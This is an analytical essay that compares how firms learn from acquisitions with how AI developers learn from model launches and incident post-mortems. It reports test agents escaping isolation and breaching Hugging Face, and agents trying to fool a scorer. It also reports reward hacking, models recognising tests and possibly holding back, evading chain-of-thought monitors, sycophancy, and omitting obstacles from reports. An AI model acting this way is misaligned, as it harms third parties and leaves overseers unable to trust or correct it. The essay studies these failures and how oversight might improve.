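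Spencer and Weisberg (1986), however, found that people who had read two relevant stories did not spontaneously use them when they met the tumour problem in a different setting. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people did apply the solution, even after a week and in a different setting, when they had been given more examples and asked detailed questions that directed them to what the examples shared. Putting two acquisition reports side by side may therefore not be enough. Someone may also have to ask what problem each acquisition posed and which part of the response solved it.

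### From a navigation course to a merger

Ellis and Davidi limited their findings to tasks with a definite right or wrong result, such as whether a soldier reached a given point, though they thought the findings would extend to matters of judgement if people received definite feedback. In Zollo's study, bank managers' ratings of their acquisitions had almost no relation to later share returns, so a debriefing at those banks might have started from a wrong view of which acquisitions had succeeded.

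An acquirer may also wait years before its next deal, whereas the soldiers tried again within days and the online puzzle-solvers within minutes. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read a review of a failed project that had already stumbled twice, and realised that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again. In most of these experiments, the person who drew the lesson also did the next task, so the results provide little evidence on whether lessons can be passed on successfully.

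*Motivating reflection habits and raising employee awareness of learning* reports that working adults find it difficult to keep up a habit of reflection. The study asked 136 employees of a European bank to reflect twice a week for eight weeks, and tested whether being able to reread their earlier entries would keep them engaged. Keeping up the habit between acquisitions would be even harder than keeping it up for eight weeks.

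The case-comparison experiments also gave people an advantage that no acquirer has, because the researchers wrote the stories, knew that both contained the same correct solution, and could leave out most misleading details. Real acquisitions share many features by accident. If two successful purchases are described by ten yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent, they will match on about five by chance. Adding a third success would reduce the accidental matches across all the cases to two or three, and adding a fourth would reduce them to about one. If the purchases come from the same industry and the same boom, many more features will match, and each new case will rule out fewer of them. Managers therefore have a reason to compare acquisitions that look different, provided they are right about which ones succeeded.

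The experiments apply more directly to some parts of an acquisition than to others. A bank that moves an acquired bank's forty branches onto its own systems over several months repeats a similar task, sees within days whether customers can use their accounts, and can change the plan before the next branch. Debriefings after each group of branches would resemble the ones in the experiments. But the buyer decides what to pay and how far to integrate the acquired bank only once per acquisition, and the results of those decisions are much harder to judge.

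## Whether frontier model launches resemble acquisitions

Like a bank merger, a model launch combines one-off decisions with recurring events. The developer decides once whether and when to release a model, and with which safeguards, but the model then has millions of conversations that the developer can count and compare.

Findings about acquisitions apply to model launches only as far as launches share the properties that make learning from acquisitions hard. In a relevant study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave and checked the forecasts after release. They did not test whether OpenAI was getting better at launching models.

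### How often launches happen

OpenAI released seven new frontier models in less than a year. The dates below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, and from OpenAI's release list and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that developers publish with the model.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
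| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The average gap between launches was 53 days up to GPT-6 Astra, or 57 days including GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic kept a similar pace, releasing five models from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about one every 49 days.

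The banks in Zollo's survey had made about eleven acquisitions each. If they made them between 1985 and 1996, each bank made about one a year, and OpenAI launched models about six times as often. Launches are therefore not rare by the standards of acquisition research. Zollo and Winter's first hypothesis implies that a developer should learn more from experience alone than an acquirer does, and gain less from also writing lessons down.

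Frontier models may launch too quickly for developers to learn from each one. Hayward found that acquisitions did best when a firm's earlier ones were neither very recent nor long past. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8, and a team that takes two months to review a launch may finish after the next one. Competition leaves developers little room to slow down. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

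The count also depends on what qualifies as a launch. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also covers an update to two of these. But OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* counts only three new model families in 2026. Whole-numbered generations are rarer still, with GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed, though. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 158.6 for GPT-5.5, although the whole number stayed the same.

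A developer's first model to reach a dangerous level of ability is a better candidate for a rare event. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company calls Critical for cybersecurity. A developer reaches each such level for the first time only once, and it then has no earlier model at that level to learn from.

Serious failures may also be rare, and a developer can learn little about how likely they are from a short run of launches. If each launch had a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, a developer would still get through seven launches without one about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷).

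### What changes from one launch to the next

Two launches by the same developer can differ in many ways at once. The table below compares OpenAI's last three Astra and Sol flagships. Its sources are OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra and the parts of the GPT-6.2 card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions.

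| | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | First OpenAI model at Critical for cybersecurity | First externally released OpenAI model at High for AI self-improvement |
| Safeguards | Stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all external use that involves tools | Stronger containment for internal training and testing |
| Users | More cautious answers for users flagged as high risk | Fewer cybersecurity refusals, but only for a smaller approved group |
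| Behaviour | Harder to jailbreak and less likely to exceed its authority | Some loss of jailbreak resistance, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports |
| Tests | A new set of alignment tests, alongside jailbreaks found in earlier rounds | A "Blocker Deception" test, absent from the contents of the September card |

Other launches are closer to repeats. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra, as cheaper versions of the same generation. It trained them "with similar methods" to Astra, according to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. A developer's launches therefore range from near-copies to models with abilities no earlier model had, much as an acquirer might buy another local bank one year and a firm of financial advisers the next.

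Research by Williams and colleagues gives some idea of how much ordinary behaviour changes. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, they took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader measured the rates in the new model's real conversations.

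Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of nine kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the other eleven changed by more. The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no more accurate on average. Among the eleven categories with larger changes, it was closer in 8.

So experience of the last launch was a good guide to only some of the new model's behaviour, and a developer relying on experience alone would not have known in advance which parts. The simulation gave some warning. Across several launches, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time.

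### Working out what caused a result

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated versions of more than 54,000 internal tasks. But OpenAI had changed the training data, the grading of the model's answers during training and much else, so the result alone doesn't show which change helped. An acquirer that replaces a target's managers and computer systems in the same year has a similar problem.

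Unlike acquirers, developers can run controlled comparisons to find out why a forecast was wrong. To explain the errors in some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues first had the model answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate of misbehaviour had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. They then compared these answers with the ones GPT-5.4 had given to conversations from GPT-5.2's users, which isolated the effect of changes in what users asked.

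Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. The largest was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. An acquirer cannot repeat a merger with the same target and a different computer system to find out what went wrong.

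Causes are harder to separate in real use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's life than between successive models. Users' habits change, and OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release. A rise in misbehaviour in the weeks after a launch may therefore have little to do with the new model.

The decisions a developer makes once per launch remain as ambiguous as an acquirer's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay reliably enough within its authority, briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. If GPT-6.2 Astra causes little trouble, that could be due to the delay, the new safeguards or changes in training. GPT-6.1 Astra might also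 have caused little trouble if OpenAI had released it.

### Which results a developer can see

Some results of a launch appear within hours or days. Engineers notice an outage almost at once, and users complain quickly if a model gets worse at their work. Rates of familiar misbehaviour take longer to measure, but they become clear once graders have read enough conversations. For these results, a developer is more like Ellis and Davidi's soldiers, who found out the same day whether they had reached each point, than like a bank that waits three years for the results of a merger to appear in its accounts.

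Even early results can conflict. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks. About two weeks later, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that the model "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". Neither is conclusive, because OpenAI was advertising a product and thezvi is one user. OpenAI's study of demand found a correlation of 0.34 between improvements on a benchmark and growth in use of its frontier models across 19 business departments. That accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation, and with so few departments it could easily be due to chance.

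Testers may disagree even about what a model can do. On biological threats, thezvi reports that OpenAI's own tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while one outside group found large improvements and another found mixed results. His preferred explanation is that the model recognised the tests and held back. If he is right, OpenAI could think a launch safer than it was, and the test scores would not correct the mistake.

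Misuse is even harder to detect. An attacker who gets useful help from a model has reason to hide it, and may split the work between several accounts or different developers' models. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and use through other companies' software from their study, for reasons such as privacy. Some kinds of misbehaviour may be more common there.

A developer may never see the harm that a safeguard prevents. Suppose it refuses 10,000 suspicious cybersecurity requests in a month. All of them may have come from students and security staff, or ten may have come from attackers who would have broken into a hospital's network. The refusals look much the same either way. If the developer relaxes the rule and hears of no attacks, it still can't tell whether the rule was unnecessary or whether attacks happened that nobody has discovered.

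Zollo's confidence trap could therefore arise here. If outages and complaints fall from one launch to the next, a developer has good evidence that it is getting better at preventing them. Its staff could easily become more confident about preventing hidden misuse too, although they have learned little about how to do so.

### Advantages that developers have over acquirers

A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to selected customers and later to everyone, whereas an acquirer usually takes on the whole target at once. The developer can also give different groups different versions. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. Comparing how the two groups use the model would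 be informative, but it would not be a fair experiment because verified security firms differ from the general public.

Releasing a model in stages helps only with problems common enough to appear among the early users. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would include such a failure only about 10 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing one would require about 30 million.

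If something goes wrong, a developer can often withdraw the model, restore the previous one or tighten its restrictions within days, whereas Quaker took three years to sell Snapple. Being able to restore the old model also helps a developer learn, because it can check whether the problem disappears. However, withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already done, and developers cannot withdraw open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, because users can download and run them themselves.

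Developers also have the advantage of being able to run the same tests on every model. OpenAI checks each new model against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds, so a lesson from one launch becomes part of the procedure for the next. Large tests also overcome the problem of small samples, which most acquirers face because they make few purchases. If GPT-5.6 Sol had received 540 flags in the 54,000 simulated tasks and GPT-6 Astra 270, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the difference. However, these results concern the model's behaviour, and a developer can't repeat its decision to release a model thousands of times.

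Developers also document launches more routinely than most acquirers document acquisitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, share many headings, including jailbreaks, users under 18 and respect for warnings. Anyone can compare results across cards, and other developers can learn from them.

OpenAI writes a system card before or at release, so the card resembles a due diligence report more than a post-mortem. It describes what the tests found and what OpenAI did about it, but not how the launch went. It may also leave out the reasons for the test results. Discussing the GPT-6.2 card, thezvi wanted more curiosity about why some scores had fallen. A reader who knows only that a score fell has little to apply to the next model.

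Williams and colleagues propose publishing forecasts in system cards and checking them after release. This would make the card partly a post-mortem, because a wrong forecast shows that the developer misunderstood something and gives it a reason to find out what. They concluded that their own largest errors probably came from differences between the software they used to generate replies and the software in the live product, and they say they have since fixed this.

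### Why lessons from earlier models go out of date

A branch bank bought in 1995 worked much like one bought in 1990, but a new model can behave in ways no earlier model did. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it was only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. A similar search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new.

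Models may also come to recognise tests. In one experiment, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read records of GPT-5.2 at work and judged whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from every group of traditional tests, and mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use. If a new model scores better than the last, it could therefore be behaving better or recognising the test better. Simulations based on real conversations largely avoid this problem, because the rates of such reasoning in them were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

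Some methods of checking a model become less reliable with newer models. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. A developer that had learned over several launches to trust the monitors would need to ask whether a launch with few warnings meant that the model behaved well or that its chain of thought revealed less.

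Past conversations become less useful for forecasting as users change what they ask for. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent conversations from OpenAI's own users. The age of the conversations is probably not the only reason for the larger error, since people joined WildChat for free access to older models and may have wanted different things from ChatGPT's users. Even recent conversations contain only what people thought worth asking the previous model, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how well the method would work if models' capabilities jumped suddenly.

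## What AI developers have written down after failures, and what happened next

After a conspicuous failure, AI developers sometimes publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and what they will change. OpenAI and Anthropic published several between April 2025 and September 2026. Only the first of the failures below arose at a launch. The others arose while a developer was running released models, or training and testing models before release.

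### The GPT-4o launch

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback from users. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this first statement "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's second one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

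OpenAI published the second statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Separate tests can easily miss such a combined effect, because an update of six changes contains 15 pairs that could interact.

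Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also warned before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users liked the update. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The users' reactions were probably weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's user trials draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had used to train the updated model. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers were good for them.

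OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when the measurements looked good. An outsider could check fairly easily whether OpenAI has a sycophancy test. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, but this is harder to check because it did not say how many testers must object or who decides when testers disagree with the measurements.

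### Faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) concerns models that were already in use. Between early August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The first initially sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. By then Anthropic had introduced the other two faults, so users were reporting different symptoms on different systems.

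Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. For example, suppose a model usually answers 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a fault spoils 0.8 per cent of its answers. The expected score falls by 0.64 points, while chance moves the score by about 1.3 points (one standard deviation). Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

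An earlier workaround had hidden one of the faults. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and the deeper fault began to affect users.

The engineers knew why they had added the workaround but not everything it did. A note explaining its purpose would not have helped, because it would have left out the same effects. Intel avoided this kind of mistake by copying every feature of a successful factory, including those that seemed irrelevant. A software company can't keep all its old code forever, but it can compare the system's answers before and after removing a workaround. To catch this fault, the comparison would have had to include the right conditions, because the fault appeared only in certain configurations and sometimes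 vanished when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task using software tools. These agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI traced some of the behaviour back to training.

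OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives several points at which its staff could have recognised the danger:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Signs that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no halt |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to a hacking test in which agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
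| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known routes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert, which they traced to the same kind of test | Began stopping the tests within hours and blocked new ones by 20 July |

Agents reached the internet by another route on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI said only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

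The lesson behind the repair of 5 and 6 July was correct but too narrow. Staff closed the routes the agents had used, and the agents found another. The staff who handled the June alert also knew that agents were exchanging messages, but according to OpenAI this was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response, who were deciding whether to resume.

Under OpenAI's plan, a monitor that raises a severe alert notifies staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In OpenAI's report, staff make that decision, although Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. The company was still building a way to stop tests when nobody responds. It also planned to define which behaviour requires escalation and who may stop, isolate or restart a test.

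The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if it had existed then, because the staff who investigated the alert found that it was real. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is only partly reassuring, because alerts had already reached staff on 27 June and 5 July. The more important change is that a test now stops after an alert unless someone can show that the alert is false. Previously, someone had to decide to stop it.

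OpenAI attributes the agents' breach to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. In training, OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating or for going outside the limits of its task, and both behaviours became more common as training went on.

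Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated separately at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI thought the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

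The two explanations suggest different precautions. Keeping answers out of reach will help if agents are looking for them, but much less if agents are trying to fool the scorer. Removing impossible tasks should help in either case, so it is the safer lesson.

METR had more evidence than any acquirer has about a merger, including some 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. But its researchers had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

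### Claude in outside tests

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission during hacking tests. It found a fourth in August. The same outside company had built all four tests. Each time, the model was told it had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in a test where it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

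Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what the company changed. Anthropic had relied mostly on the test environment being set up correctly. It now asks outside testers to check the environment's isolation before every test, confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model exactly what is off limits and monitor the model in real time. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until these rules were in place, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

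Anthropic had already tried to improve its security in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new features. It later acknowledged that it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies.

*A changed explanation.* In July Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In a longer review in September, the company withdrew that explanation because it had taken the models' written reasoning too much at face value. It now thought the models had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real.

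Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered information. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. One instruction may therefore not correct both models, even though their incidents look alike.

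The fourth incident in the September review happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed for about seven months, so Anthropic could not learn from it during that time. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records but missed the relevant ones. A later search covered about 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

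Anthropic's pre-release checks now include tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models appear safer, but their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse than in the test, because they acted harmfully only after producing text that correctly described the environment as simulated.

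*Cheating in training.* Anthropic has a longer record of dealing with reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task as intended. The company noticed the problem in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training and began building tools to detect it. In February 2026 it saw signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks responsible. By spring, staff were creating training tasks faster than the company could check them. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of them as defective and allowed the flagged tasks back only after repairs.

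In this case, Anthropic repeatedly spent resources applying a lesson, but the problem persisted. Some defective tasks passed the automated checks, and staff dismissed warnings about others as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

It also tested the lesson by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then putting it through simulated hacking tests. The model broke out of its simulated isolation and attacked other simulated systems. Before this training, the same model had not misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that defective tasks can cause such behaviour, but it does not show that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the rate of such reasoning did not rise during training.

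### Lessons and later events

The table below shows what became of each lesson. A dash means that the published accounts discussed here contain no further information on the matter, so a failure may still have occurred.

| Event | Lesson stated | Rule or test written | Documented later use | Similar failure since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (launch) | Good measurements can hide bad behaviour | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a launch | Possibly, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | — |
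| Claude's answers get worse (released models) | Tests were too noisy | More sensitive tests, run on live systems | — | — |
| Claude learns to cheat (training) | Defective tasks teach bad behaviour | Automated checks; every repaired task needs new approval | Three days of training discarded; one-month freeze | Some defective tasks remained in training |
| Hugging Face breach (testing and training) | No single barrier is enough | Pause unless an alert is shown to be false; stricter isolation | Strictest security required for work on Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay reliably within its authority |
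| Claude enters real systems (outside testing) | Testers need several barriers and clear limits | Rules for outside testers; tests that recreate the incidents | Outside testing resumed under the new rules | Newer models still acted harmfully in simulations |

GPT-6.1 Astra appears twice because it supports two readings. If Bloomberg is right about why OpenAI held it back, a tendency like the one behind the Hugging Face breach had appeared again, but OpenAI found it before release and acted on it. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI's promise of May 2025 would require it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it might have done so without that promise, so soon after a widely reported breach.

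GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November after a brief pause in training, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had a test for this and released the model anyway. Whether the release was a reasonable trade-off or departed from the 2025 promise depends on how serious OpenAI judged the problem to be.

### Did writing change the decisions?

The published report on Hugging Face came out after OpenAI's main decisions, so it is unlikely to have caused them. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests by 20 July and stopped training the research model on 25 July. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Zollo and Winter would expect people to learn while working out what to write, so the investigation behind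 the report may still have influenced the later decisions.

The stricter security standard is better evidence of a lesson carried forward. OpenAI applied it to all work on Astra and on hacking, and in August kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met it. This delayed work on its next flagship, which the company probably wouldn't have accepted for a rule it didn't intend to enforce.

The clearest effect of a published account was on another company. Anthropic says it found its own incidents in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and it used the details OpenAI published to build its simulations. Beckman and Haunschild found that acquirers can benefit from the varied experience of companies they are linked to. Developers can learn from each other in a similar way, but only from failures that someone discloses.

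The lessons that failed were mostly specific. OpenAI closed particular routes and agents found another, and Anthropic secured its own systems but overlooked outside tests. A rule such as "pause unless the alert is shown to be false" can cover a failure that nobody has imagined, which is the advantage Eisenhardt and Martin saw in simple rules. But the rule only works if a monitor raises an alert. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on records of the incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning, which treated the targets as simulated.

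Written rules also matter more when experienced people leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems and a former leader of its AI safety teams recently left. Their successors will depend more on what the two wrote down. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign, but Axios found no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would keep allowing enough time for safety.

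This evidence doesn't test whether written reviews work. Developers choose which failures to publish, and there is no similar developer for comparison that had the same failures and wrote nothing. Developers also write public posts partly for customers, journalists and regulators. Their staff may have received more detailed internal instructions, or none.

Counting published failures would not settle the matter either. Suppose a developer has 20 serious failures one year and detects five of them, then has ten the next year and detects eight. If it published every failure it detected, its published count would rise even though its failures had halved. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it will report and when, which would make its record easier to interpret.

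### What an outside assessor could ask to see

According to The Decoder, METR says an independent investigator should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour behind an incident and whether the planned remedies would reliably address its root causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic covers an initial eight weeks and gives it access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

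An assessor who wanted to know whether a developer had learned from its reviews would also need records of the next launch:

- the rule as staff could read it on the day of the launch, with its owner, its conditions and any changes since the failure;
- the release decision, including who objected, which tests the model failed and why the developer went ahead or stopped;
- every severe alert since the rule took effect, with the time staff took to respond and their reasons for any decision not to pause;
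- a list of all failures above a fixed level of severity, including unpublished ones, and the number of tests or conversations searched to find them.

For GPT-4o, the second of these would show whether testers' doubts have ever delayed a later launch. An assessor should ask about launches that went ahead as well as those that did not. If, for example, testers objected to eight launches and OpenAI stopped one, the promise has had some effect, but much less than the GPT-6.1 Astra case alone would suggest.

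The assessor should separately check alerts that staff dismissed, because Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some valid ones. The assessor could read a random sample instead of all of them. If 5 per cent of dismissals were mistaken, a sample of 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistaken dismissal (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

The assessor could also test the developer's new monitors on failures that their builders had not seen. OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring would have given more than a day's warning comes from the same incident that led it to expand that monitoring. Testing OpenAI's monitors on Anthropic's incidents, and vice versa, would be fairer, provided each company kept some of its records unpublished until the test.

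A developer could create the missing comparison group by introducing a new review procedure in half of its testing teams a few months before the rest. During those months, an assessor could compare how quickly the two halves responded to staged alerts. The comparison would need staged alerts because serious failures are too rare, and a developer can stage as many as it likes.
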